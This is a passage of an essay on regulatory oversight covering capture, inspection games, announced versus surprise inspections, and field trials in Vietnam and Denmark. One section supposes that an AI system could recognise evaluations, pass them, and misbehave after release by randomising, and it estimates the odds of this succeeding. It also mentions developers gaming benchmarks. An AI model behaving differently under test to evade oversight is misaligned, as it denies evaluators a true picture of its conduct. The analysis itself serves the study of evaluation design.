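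If the inspector let the managers choose the limit themselves, it would always be 2 milligrams too loose. That gives a squared error of only 0.01, so handing over the decision beats asking for advice. But this holds only if the bias really is that small and nobody minds that every error favours the factory, and the neighbours would mind. A ceiling on what the managers can choose, such as the upper end of the European Union's emission ranges, would at least limit the damage if the inspector had underestimated their bias.

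### Adding an adviser with opposite interests

An inspector who doubts the factory can ask somebody else as well. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, analysed a decision-maker who consults two well-informed experts in turn. When both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second one never helps. A trade association that also wants loose limits would add nothing to what the factory had said, and forty letters from similar companies might be worth little more than one. (In practice the other companies may know things about their own plants that the first one doesn't.)

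When the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. An exaggeration that benefits the factory harms the neighbours, which gives them a reason to expose it, so the inspector can put more trust in a figure that neither side disputes. The inspector still does not learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal it. This is a reason to let the two sides answer each other instead of only collecting a statement from each.

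The neighbours in this model know as much about the filters as the managers do, whereas real neighbours mostly know about the dirt on their washing. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a legal remedy for this imbalance, called tripartism. A public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, join the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

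A residents' association with these rights could read the factory's test results, attend the meeting about the limit, and go to court if the inspectorate ignored a breach. The factory would then gain much less by buying the inspectorate's silence, because the association would also have seen the results.

A firm that can win over an inspector may also be able to win over the chairman of the residents' association, perhaps by paying for a sports ground. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that the role of watchdog should stay open to challenge. If one group becomes too friendly with the firm, a rival can expose it and take its place, so the firm would have to keep winning over new critics. Their argument is persuasive in a city with several active groups, but much less so in a small town where most families depend on the firm for work.

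Money is a harder problem, because the right to read the whole file is little help to volunteers who cannot get through it. Wagner proposes, among other things, appointing advocates for the missing groups. Moss and Carpenter cite more hopeful research in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book on capture. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull studied consumer groups and concluded that scattered interests organise far more successfully than capture theory predicts, partly because people regard them as legitimate. Daniel Schwarcz's analysis of programmes that represent consumers before regulators suggests that they work when the representatives agree on what they want and have expertise as well as legitimacy.

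In Laffont and Tirole's model, a Congress that does not know the firm's costs settles for lower output. Environmentalists who want less pollution may therefore prefer Congress to stay ignorant, as the firm does. When the government cannot do without the plant, a better-organised environmental group can leave the firm with more profit. This result may well reverse if closure is a real option, and Laffont and Tirole accept that groups can do good when they bring in information and check on the agency. An inspector choosing a second adviser therefore needs one who gains from telling the inspector the truth, because opposing the firm over the outcome is not enough.

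### How common is capture?

These theories explain how capture could happen, but an industry's approval of a decision doesn't prove that it did. Moss and Carpenter argue that observers have often inferred capture from thin evidence. A classic example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which people commonly attribute to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

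Their book also includes a study of MSHA, the mine safety agency, by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer. Gordon and Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed how the agency acted, beyond any industry influence, and that it became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, so it was not simply serving mine operators.

Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, shows why honest oversight of a complicated industry can look like capture. Regulators need information that only the companies have, and the companies can use this to their advantage. The resulting rule may still be better for the public than a ban or no rule. In the simple case of the invented inspector, raising the limit from 20 to 23 after the managers say "high" looks like giving in, but on average it brings the limit closer to the right one.

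The right remedy depends on whether capture is weak or strong. Suppose a rule brings $100 million in benefits and costs $60 million, for a net benefit of $40 million. If the industry's influence wastes $25 million of that, the public is still $15 million better off with the rule, so scrapping it would be a mistake. If the influence wastes $50 million, the public would do better to repeal or replace the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such strong capture is quite rare. Others put more weight on the danger. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives capture as one of several reasons to avoid new AI-specific laws.

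Moss and Carpenter argue convincingly that some of the older accusations proved little. Their view that strong capture is rare is less convincing, because some kinds of capture leave few traces. James Kwak, another contributor, describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. Such an agency's records would contain no evidence of bribes or threats. An overloaded agency that gives in on a technical point may also leave no clear sign. A lack of proof is therefore weaker evidence against these kinds of capture than against bribery.

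The book's case for prevention rests on differences between agencies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had been much more independent of the industries they regulate and had built up their own scientific expertise. In a study of transport rules, Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from state and local officials could offset the influence of business. Kwak suggests appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. This would be better suited to cultural capture than a ban on bribes, because culturally captured officials think they are doing the right thing.

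Dividing oversight among several regulators can reduce one kind of capture but make another worse. Laffont and David Martimort argued for dividing it because a firm would then find it harder to strike a corrupt bargain with any regulator. McCarty's work suggests the opposite for complicated industries such as finance, where the regulators' main weakness is a shortage of expertise. Splitting a small group of specialists among several agencies could leave each agency more dependent on what the companies say.

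## When surprise deters and when announcement works better

An inspectorate can consult the factory, the neighbours and its own devil's advocate, but it still has to send someone to measure the smoke. American mining law forbids advance notice of mine inspections. A branch of mathematics that grew out of arms control gives a more detailed answer to the question of what to announce, in which the inspector hides some facts and publishes others.

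Dresher's 1962 RAND Corporation paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events within a fixed period. Under a nuclear test ban, for instance, the inspector might be allowed to investigate only a few of the many tremors that could be secret explosions. Mathematicians now call such problems inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who might gain by breaking a rule and who plans around the inspector. The survey *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, covers later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

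### How often an inspector must come

Suppose that running the presses at full speed on worn filter bags earns the factory an extra $10,000 a day, and that the penalty is $100,000 if an inspector comes that day. If the chance of a visit is *p*, cheating for a day costs the factory *p* × $100,000 on average. It doesn't pay if

*p* × penalty > gain, so *p* > 10,000/100,000, or 10 per cent.

Unpredictable visits on slightly more than one day in ten are therefore enough to deter the factory. If the factory must also hand back the day's gain as well as pay the full $100,000, the threshold falls to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If inspectors spot only half of the violations in front of them, the original 10 per cent threshold doubles to 20 per cent.

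In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) applied the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Inspectors there should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the city's actual figures were close to this. The city treasurer had complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, but that is a poor measure of their worth, because if they checked everyone, everyone would buy a ticket and the fines would bring in nothing.

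The calculation no longer holds if the factory gets advance notice and can comply for one day only. A 10 per cent chance of a visit each day means about 36 visits a year. A factory that knows the dates can fit new bags for those 36 days and cheat on the other 329, earning $3.29 million and paying no fines. A larger penalty would not help, because the factory would never pay it.

The model assumes that people obey only when they benefit from it, which is unfair to many of them. Arms control officials have often complained that analysts treat even governments that have signed a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replied that you can't show that inspections make obedience worthwhile without asking what a government would gain by disobeying.

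### Publishing the odds but not the date

Whether the inspectorate should tell the factory its chance of being visited depends partly on what happens when the factory has to estimate that chance itself.

Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate $1,000. A day of cheating does $20,000 of harm to the neighbours, and catching it that day prevents half of the harm. If the factory always obeyed, visits would be a waste of money and the inspectorate would stop making them. The factory would then start cheating, and the inspectorate would come back. Neither side can settle on a fixed habit, so each ends up acting unpredictably. The inspectorate visits 10 per cent of the time, as before. The factory cheats just often enough to make a visit barely worth its cost:

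chance of cheating × $10,000 = $1,000, so the factory cheats on one day in ten.

Harm and visits together then cost the public an average of $2,000 a day.

Suppose the inspectorate instead announces that it will visit on slightly more than 10 per cent of days, chosen at random, and the factory believes it. The factory would then expect to lose money by cheating on any day, so it stops. The public pays only for the visits, at about $100 a day. The factory is no worse off than before, because the fines had already cancelled out what it gained by cheating. The inspectorate visits about as often in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the announcement.

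Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, developed this idea. He noted that only the inspector can use it. A party that has promised to obey the rules cannot announce that it will break them one day in ten.

The announcement must be credible, which is hard to sustain once everyone obeys, because every visit then finds nothing and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, imagines choosing the days with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds outsiders can verify. The neutral inspection plans that the US Supreme Court accepted in the Barlow case could also add credibility, since employers are more likely to believe a plan that officials cannot easily abandon.

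A fixed budget of visits causes another problem, because the factory can break the rules safely once the visits are used up. Von Stengel's version of Dresher's game models this. Suppose the factory wants to dump one tank of waste in the next ten days, with the same $10,000 gain and $100,000 penalty, and the inspectorate has a single visit to use. The inspectorate's best plan gives each of the first nine days a 1 in 19 chance of a visit and the last day a 10 in 19 chance. It should usually hold the visit back, because the factory won't dump while the visit remains. But there is a 9 in 19 chance that the visit comes before the last day, and the factory can then dump the tank safely.

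An inspectorate can avoid this by deciding at random each day whether to visit, so that a visit on Monday doesn't change the chance of one on Tuesday. Its costs then become unpredictable, because a month could by chance have twice the usual number of visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, and use a public randomising device.

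### Too few police for the road

All this assumes that the inspector can visit often enough to deter. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked what to do when the inspector can't. Suppose the police can watch 5 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains 1 unit of benefit from each mile of speeding.

A driver gains 1 from each mile of speeding and, if the police hide, has a 5 per cent chance of meeting them on that mile. With a fine of 30, speeding costs 1.5 a mile on average, so drivers obey everywhere. With a fine of 10, it costs only 0.5, so drivers speed everywhere and pay the occasional fine. In that case the police should announce where they are, because nobody will pay 10 to gain 1, so drivers will at least slow down on the miles they are policing.

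| Fine | Miles on which drivers obey if the police hide | Miles on which drivers obey if the police announce their positions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the patrol is better when the fine exceeds 20, and announcing it is better when the fine is between 1 and 20. Hiding is also riskier. If the police have misjudged how much drivers gain from speeding, and the gain is really 1.6 a mile, a hidden patrol with a fine of 30 deters nobody, while an announced one still prevents speeding on its 5 miles. The police can choose those miles to include the road past the school.

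The police can do better still by announcing a zone and hiding within it. With a fine of 10, drivers obey if their chance of meeting the police is above 10 per cent, and enough police to cover 5 miles can provide that chance across a 49-mile zone. The zone protects almost ten times as much road as publishing the exact positions. The same reasoning can justify occasional bursts of intense policing. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police with various aims, and found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

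An inspectorate with small fines and few staff may achieve more by announcing that it is checking filter bags this quarter than by making a general threat that nobody takes seriously. It should still keep the inspection dates secret.

Whether inspections should be predictable also depends on the kind of work being inspected. Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* models a worker on a long project who is fired if an inspection finds them shirking. Predictable inspections are best when the work mainly produces breakthroughs, as in research, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Most of the work that safety inspectors check is meant to prevent breakdowns.

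### Tests whose content is known

Lazear was mainly interested in school examinations, where the 100 miles become 100 topics, of which the examination covers 5. If students don't know which topics will come up, those who find learning easy or care a lot about the result will study everything, but those who find learning very hard will give up. Announcing the 5 topics and "teaching to the test" gets the second group to learn something, but the first group then learns less.

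The argument for surprise depends on the test covering only a sample of the conduct that matters. A driving examiner can publish every manoeuvre in advance because a learner who masters them all can more or less drive. But if a teacher publishes the 5 questions out of 100 that will be on an exam, students can skip the other 95. An overseer deciding whether to reveal a test should therefore ask how much of the conduct that matters would remain untested.

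Like the strong student, AI laboratories have plenty of money and a lot at stake in the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who choose training examples that closely resemble a known test, which has much the same effect as memorising the answers.

Testing AI adds a complication, because the system itself may behave differently when it recognises a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats this as an inspection game. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and, if it complies, may release a second copy into the world. If the second copy cannot tell that the test is over, the AI cannot save its good behaviour for the test. It might still get past the test and misbehave after release by acting at random. Suppose it gains only if it does both. By misbehaving half the time, it would succeed in one case out of four. If it had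 to pass ten such tests first, even its best strategy would succeed only about one time in thirty.

### A bank regulator's secret model

Hiding a test can also frighten people away from things they ought to do. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies this problem in banking. In a stress test, a regulator uses statistical models to estimate how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined crisis. A bank that does badly may have to reduce its risks. Banks complain that they can fail despite their best efforts because they don't know how the models work. The US Federal Reserve, which began to reveal more about its models in 2019, has worried that full disclosure would let banks take on more of the risks the models miss.

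In Leitner and Williams's theory, a bank chooses between a risky investment and a safe one. The bank knows better than the regulator how the risky investment would perform in a crisis, but wants to choose it even when society would lose. The regulator uses a model to estimate that performance imperfectly. If the estimate falls below a pass mark, the bank must switch to the safe investment and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

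In an invented example, half of the risky loans on offer are good and would each bring society $1 million, and half are bad and would each cost it $1 million. The bank earns $1 million from either kind. The regulator's model passes 80 per cent of the good loans and 30 per cent of the bad ones.

If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes every loan that will pass, including bad loans that the model has misjudged, which is the gaming that regulators fear. Society gains an average of ½ × (0.8 − 0.3), or $250,000, per loan on offer.

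If the model is secret, the bank must consider the chance of failing, which we can assume costs it $1 million. A good loan is still worth proposing, since an 80 per cent chance of earning $1 million outweighs a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million, but a bad loan would probably fail. The bank therefore uses its own knowledge to reject bad loans, and society's average gain rises to ½ × 0.8 × $1 million, or $400,000.

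But if failing costs the bank $5 million, the bank considers even the good loans too risky and proposes none. Society gains nothing, so publication would have been better.

The regulator can also keep the model secret and make the test easier. If 95 per cent of good loans and 60 per cent of bad ones would pass, the cautious bank starts proposing the good loans again and still avoids the bad ones. Society then gains $475,000, the best result so far. More generally, Leitner and Williams proved that in their model, a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

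The result fails when banks differ greatly and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them. If one bank dreads failing the test and another hardly cares, any test easy enough to reassure the first lets the second propose every bad loan it can find. Publishing the model is then better, because it at least gets the cautious bank to lend. With a fixed pass mark, the regulator should publish if secrecy would do more harm by deterring good loans than it would do good by preventing bad ones.

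Partial disclosure can work better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. The regulator might tell a bank only when the model rates an investment very highly. The bank will abuse these disclosures, but it will take their absence as a warning and be more careful with its other investments. The journal version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), notes that this may be worthwhile when banks have a large appetite for risk or when running short of capital would do little damage. Showing how the model treats a few sample portfolios can backfire, however, because many banks may copy them and a single shock could then hurt them all at once.

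Like the inspector with the roulette wheel, this regulator must keep its word even when that is inconvenient. It will sometimes have to fail a bank over a loan that looks worthwhile, because otherwise banks would have little reason to take the threat of failure seriously. The theory also assumes that the bank understands its risks better than the regulator does. If it doesn't, secrecy is less useful, since its main benefit is making the bank rely on its own judgement.

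### When the assumptions fail

The case against advance notice was strongest for a factory that could clean up overnight and go back to its old ways the next day. Many violations are harder to hide. A company that needs six months to replace a ventilation system can't do it with a week's notice. Cleaning up temporarily can also cost too much. If inspectors come every 30 days on a known date, the factory can earn $290,000 by cheating on the 29 days in between. It is cheaper to stay clean if cleaning up for the visit and then undoing the work costs more than that.

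Some violations also leave traces. Avenhaus considers a nuclear plant that faces a thorough inspection at the end of each year, on a date everyone knows. That inspection is certain to reveal an earlier violation, such as missing plutonium, so surprise isn't needed to catch the plant. Extra inspections during the year are still useful because they shorten the delay before detection, which matters a great deal if somebody is building a bomb. An inspector of dust needs surprise much more, because dust blows away.

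News of surprise inspections can also leak. Avenhaus suspected that Munich's regular fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. If the factory hears about half of all visits beforehand, the inspectorate must raise its visits from 10 per cent of days to about 18 per cent to keep the same deterrent on days without a warning. Visits can become predictable even without a leak. American nursing homes get no notice of inspections, but Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that the homes slacken after one inspection and increase their efforts as the next approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. More frequent visits don't always help. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, found that fish sellers in Chile learned the inspectors' routine faster when inspectors came more often.

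Most agencies have far too few inspectors to visit on 10 per cent of days. If the true figure is 2 per cent and the agency publishes it, the factory will learn that cheating is safe, so the agency may prefer to keep quiet and hope that people overestimate it. That can work for a while, but companies talk to each other and will eventually work out how rarely inspectors come. Raising the penalty to more than $500,000 would in theory restore deterrence, provided that the factory could pay it and a court would impose it. Otherwise the agency, like Lazear's police with the small fine, should concentrate its visits on an announced fifth of the factories, presumably the most dangerous ones.

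Large penalties are also hard on people who break a rule by accident or whom an inspector wrongly accuses. Inspectors' mistakes weaken deterrence too. Suppose a visit catches 90 per cent of cheats but condemns 10 per cent of honest factories. Obeying the rule then reduces the chance of a penalty at each visit by only 80 percentage points, so visits must rise from 10 per cent of days to 12.5 per cent. In Avenhaus's analysis, false alarms also make inspections less attractive to the inspector, and the inspected party then cheats some of the time. If the inspector can credibly announce how sensitive the alarm will be, obeying becomes worthwhile again, although some innocent parties will still set it off.

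An inspectorate can reduce honest errors by explaining exactly what a rule requires and how inspectors will measure compliance. A manager who has misread the rule about soot-blowing can use that explanation to correct the mistake without knowing when the inspector will arrive.

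## Field experiments on consultation, notice and audits

Researchers have worked with governments to choose at random which organisations get consulted, warned or audited. They wanted to find out what real organisations do, since theories of inspection predict only what a calculating factory would do. Random choice makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Only a handful of these trials bear on consultation, and each covers one or two stages of oversight.

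### Asking Vietnamese firms about a chemical safety rule

In *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig tested consultation at the rule-writing stage. In 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government, agreed to ask ordinary firms about the draft. The law already required ministries to post drafts for 60 days of public comment, but many ministries ignored this requirement, and large, well-connected firms had most of the influence.

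The researchers started with a tax list of 18,701 firms in and around Hanoi. Telephone calls removed most of them, because many had closed and others did not use chemicals. That left 2,635 firms, of which 1,200 agreed to take part. A research team visited each one and asked for the chief executive. What happened next depended on the group to which the firm had been randomly assigned:

- The control firms watched a video of about seven minutes on the chamber's general efforts to collect the views of business.
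- The informed firms received the draft rule and a summary of 11 clauses that were likely to cost them money or effort, and watched a video explaining those clauses.
- The consulted firms got everything that the informed firms got, and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it. They later received a report on the changes to the draft.

About 13 months after the first visit, the chamber sent experienced chemical safety auditors to all three groups. It presented the visit as free advice on how to comply with the new rule. The auditors, who did not know the purpose of the study, first interviewed a manager and then asked to see the factory floor. If the firm agreed, they rated it on ten clauses. (The ministry had dropped the eleventh because it was too complicated to monitor.)

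| | Control | Informed | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms interviewed again | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let the auditor onto the factory floor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Compliance score, counting a refusal as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

About 30 per cent of each group dropped out between the visits. Because the rates were so similar, the dropouts probably did not distort the comparison.

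Firms also said whether they thought officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8 to 73.4 per cent among consulted firms. Among control firms it rose from 52.4 to 69.2 per cent, perhaps because they too had received polite visits and a flattering video. The rise was 6.8 percentage points larger among consulted firms, which had started slightly lower. This result rests on one survey question, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance under a simpler method.

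The online appendix to *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* shows that consultation raised factory access by 7.6 percentage points and compliance by 3.8, compared with control firms. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from roughly 1 to 14 points for access and from just above 0 to 7 for compliance. Once the analysis also allows for differences between individual auditors, the gain in compliance shrinks to 2.7 points and could easily be chance. Malesky and Taussig report larger gains of 9.3 points for access and 5.5 for compliance. They describe these as comparisons with control firms, as does *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies. But the way the regressions are set up, both figures compare consulted firms with informed ones.

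The gains came from small and medium-sized firms. Among firms with 10 to 200 employees, compliance was 8 points higher for those that were consulted. Among firms with more than 200, consulted firms did much worse than the others. Malesky and Taussig do not put much weight on this result, and a subgroup result can be due to chance. Still, the trial gives no support for expecting the same benefit from consulting large companies, which in Vietnam were already used to the government listening to them.

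### Consulted or merely informed?

A consulted firm learns what a rule requires, and that alone might help it comply. The experiment tested this with the informed firms, which saw the same draft, summary and video but were not asked for their opinion. They were no more likely than control firms to open their factories or to comply, so early information did not explain the result.

The experiment separates the effect of being consulted from the effect of being informed well but not perfectly. Firms study a clause when they answer questions about it, and consulted firms were more likely than informed firms to remember the draft a year later. Consulted firms had also received the extra report. To check whether the report mattered, the researchers sent it to 97 randomly chosen informed firms. It made no visible difference to them, and consulted firms still scored 6.8 points higher on compliance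 than the informed firms that received it.

Malesky and Taussig conclude that being asked to comment made firms see the government as a more legitimate regulator, as theories of procedural legitimacy predict. They point out that only 28 per cent of the consulted firms made a comment substantial enough to be useful to the ministry. The effect of consultation grew when the researchers removed those firms and similar firms from the other groups, so the invitation to comment seems to have mattered more than the comments themselves.

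One result in the appendix fits this explanation poorly. The auditors also checked two clauses of the same rule that nobody had discussed with the firms, and two requirements from a separate fire safety rule. Consulted firms did no better on any of these. If consultation had made firms respect the regulator more, they should have been somewhat more careful about all its rules. Perhaps the questions drew managers' attention to particular clauses, or made them suspect that someone would come back to check. Malesky and Taussig list active learning and the fear of enforcement as possibilities to test further.

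### Behind closed doors

More than a third of the firms refused to let the auditor onto the factory floor, and consulted firms refused less often. This difference complicates the compliance result, because nobody knows the conditions inside the firms that refused. Malesky and Taussig counted each refusal as zero compliance, reasoning that a firm that turns away free advice probably has something to hide.

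Among the firms that let the auditor in, compliance was about 60 per cent in all three groups, so the difference in the headline scores comes entirely from how many firms gave access. Of every 100 control firms, 60 let the auditor in and scored 60 per cent on average, which gives the group a score of 36. Of every 100 consulted firms, 66 did so with the same average, which gives a score of just under 40.

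If the firms that refused instead complied with 30 per cent of the clauses, the control group's true score would be 48 and the consulted group's just under 50, which halves the difference. If they complied with 60 per cent, like the other firms, the difference would vanish. Malesky and Taussig ran a fuller version of this calculation and found that the effect stays statistically significant as long as the firms that refused complied with no more than 32 per cent of the clauses on average.

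The bias could also run the other way if consultation persuaded some of the worse factories to allow access, lowering the consulted group's average. If the six extra firms in every hundred complied with only 30 per cent of the clauses, for example, the other 60 must have averaged 63 per cent for the group to reach 60. That would be a real improvement, but it would not show in the raw figures. Under the least and most favourable assumptions about the extra firms, the effect on compliance ranges from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 7.8.

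Comparing firms only in districts where auditors got into more than 80 per cent of factories avoids most of this guesswork. Consulted firms there scored about 6 points higher than informed ones, but only 207 firms were left, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 15 points.

The finding that consulted firms were readier to let the oversight body's experts in is more solid. That readiness helps the body even if the factories are no safer when the experts visit. But the researchers had not said in advance that they would test access, and the visits were voluntary. An inspector with a legal right of entry would gain less from firms' willingness.

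Malesky and Taussig caution that consultation may do less for rules on pollution or food safety, where other people suffer most of the harm. A chemical fire, by contrast, hurts the firm that causes it, and owners of small Vietnamese firms tend to work on site, so they had selfish reasons to follow good advice.

### Did the comments improve the rule?

The experiment cannot show whether comments made the rule more workable or weaker, because all 1,200 firms faced the same final rule. Any change would have affected control firms as much as consulted ones. Before the results were in, the researchers acknowledged in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, that "a highly successful experiment would appear as a non-result". To get round this, they planned to have 100 other firms and a panel of 30 safety experts and workers compare the versions from before and after the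 comments, without knowing which was which.

Malesky and Taussig (2019) carried out a version of this plan in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, and they also describe how the first draft was written. The drafting committee, which had no chemist, downloaded other countries' rules, visited two large companies, and copied most of the internal standards of one of them, a state-owned enterprise. That company used only chemicals whose fires water can put out, so the draft required only water-based extinguishers. A firm with other chemicals could have obeyed the rule only by keeping the wrong extinguisher. Several of the firms being regulated knew what the officials did not, and the committee corrected the mistake after they pointed it out.

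Other changes look less sound. The draft banned welding within 20 metres of a chemical store. One consulted firm asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood between the welding and the store. The committee cut the distance to 15 metres for everybody, whether or not there was a wall.

Chemical safety experts judged whether each revision made workers safer. By the 2019 paper's count, firms had influenced eight clauses. The experts thought the revisions to two of these made workers safer, three made them less safe and three did neither. Of the six clauses that the ministry revised on expert advice alone, two made workers safer and one made them less safe. This seems to count against consultation, though with so few clauses the difference may be due to chance.

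The verdict on consultation also depends on whether firms are held responsible for a clause when officials adopt only half of their suggestion. The appendix to the earlier experiment attributes only three changes directly to firms' comments, and the rest, including the welding distance, to the committee itself or to other government experts. On that stricter count, the comments made two clauses safer and left one neutral, which supports a more favorable view of consultation.

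The survey asked 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the original trial, to choose between the old and new wording of all 14 clauses. Nobody told them which version was newer or which clauses firms had influenced. After adjustment for the experts' safety ratings, managers had a 60 per cent chance of preferring the new wording where firms had influenced it, against 39 per cent where only experts had. The gap was wider among managers asked which wording best protected employees (24 points) than among those asked which best suited business (17 points). Malesky and Taussig take this as a sign that firms' comments improved the law instead of watering it down. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference between the two gaps is significant only at the 10 per cent level and managers' opinions about what protects employees don't measure employees' safety.

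The researchers also told some managers in the survey that more than 400 small and medium-sized firms had advised on the revisions, and told the others that the advice had come from safety experts. Managers who heard about the firms were 19 percentage points less likely to agree that officials use regulations to extract bribes. This suggests that a ministry could consult a sample of firms and tell the rest, which would be cheaper than consulting them all. But two in five managers answered "don't know", and the researchers had to estimate those answers statistically. Hearing about the other firms also did not improve managers' opinion of the particular clauses.

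Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The danger of not listening to firms*, found that taking part in drafting a rule made Vietnamese firms more likely to comply with it only if they thought the government had been responsive. Firms that took part and saw no response were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part.

This seems to conflict with the field experiment, in which the ministry took up few suggestions but consulted firms still behaved a little better. The response report may explain the difference, because it described what had changed and included answers to some of the firms' comments. Many firms had also suggested nothing specific, so they had little to be disappointed about. The 2017 result may also exaggerate the danger, since a manager who dislikes a rule may both complain that nobody listened and break the rule, without the first causing the second. The researchers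 had hoped to settle the question by randomly varying the government's response, but too few firms made substantive comments.

### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

The best trial of advance notice comes from Denmark, where visiting professionals regularly check public hospitals against national standards in accreditation surveys. Doctors had complained that preparing for the announced visits took time away from patients, and critics said that hospitals made themselves look better than usual for the visits. The national accreditation institute therefore funded a trial of advance notice. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that trial.

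*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in which 23 of the 30 public hospitals agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with its management. Such meetings normally follow a survey, so every hospital assumed that the surveyors would come just before the meeting. At the unannounced hospitals, the surveyors came about three months earlier than expected.

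Each team of one doctor and one nurse spent two days checking 113 indicators on several wards. Hospitals that knew the date fully met 96.5 per cent of the indicators, compared with 96.0 per cent for hospitals that didn't know it. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better for the hospitals that didn't know. The indicators most critical to patient safety showed no clear difference either.

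How much this null result proves depends partly on the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. Ehlers and colleagues planned for 98 per cent power to detect a gap of 5 points. Two wards in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, however, so 700 checks in one hospital are worth far less than 700 checks in different ones. Statisticians express this as a correlation, and the number of independent checks that the data are worth is roughly

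*total checks ÷ [1 + (checks per hospital − 1) × correlation].*

The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.01, which would make their 16,202 checks equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. They later measured it at 0.11, which makes them equivalent to about 200. The margin of error would then be around 5 points either way, and the trial could easily have missed the difference it was designed to detect. The published interval is much narrower. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling whole hospitals, which should account for the similarity between wards, but the calculation failed in 22 of 100 attempts. The published interval is hard to reconcile with the 5-point margin, so it may be too narrow.

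Even that interval does not rule out an important effect. Hospitals given notice of an inspection failed only 3.5 per cent of the checks. If the failure rate were 2.5 percentage points higher in surprise inspections, inspectors would find about 70 per cent more problems.

The hospitals also had unusually little reason to try to impress the surveyors, because the results stayed private and could not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date may have chosen not to make special preparations, although they found no evidence of an agreement to do so. Thirteen of the 23 hospitals had volunteered for an extra survey, and the seven that declined may have been busy preparing for a real one.

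The type of standard also matters. Most of the indicators measured whether staff followed written guidelines, for example when identifying patients or giving them medicines. A nurse who isn't used to checking wristbands may well forget even with a surveyor watching. Such habits are harder to change for a visit than the filter bags in the factory example.

Finally, the trial tested only whether surprise inspections find more faults. Supporters of surprise inspections also hope that hospitals which never know the date will keep up their standards all year. The hospitals inspected by surprise in the trial thought they knew the date, so they had no reason to do this. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, an Australian study plan, notes that the Danish trial did not examine hospitals' safety culture. Australia has made short-notice assessment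 compulsory for its hospitals, after its own trial in 2017.

In a small Dutch study, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited nursing homes first without warning and later with it. The surprise visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, which is consistent with the Danish result on the number of faults, but they gave inspectors a better insight into the care that residents received. Announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organised, presumably because the managers and their paperwork were there. Since the surprise visit always came first, inspectors already knew the home when they returned, which may have helped them find as many risks on the announced visit. The researchers also looked for earlier studies comparing the two methods and found only three relevant articles.

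### Telling Indonesian villages that auditors would come

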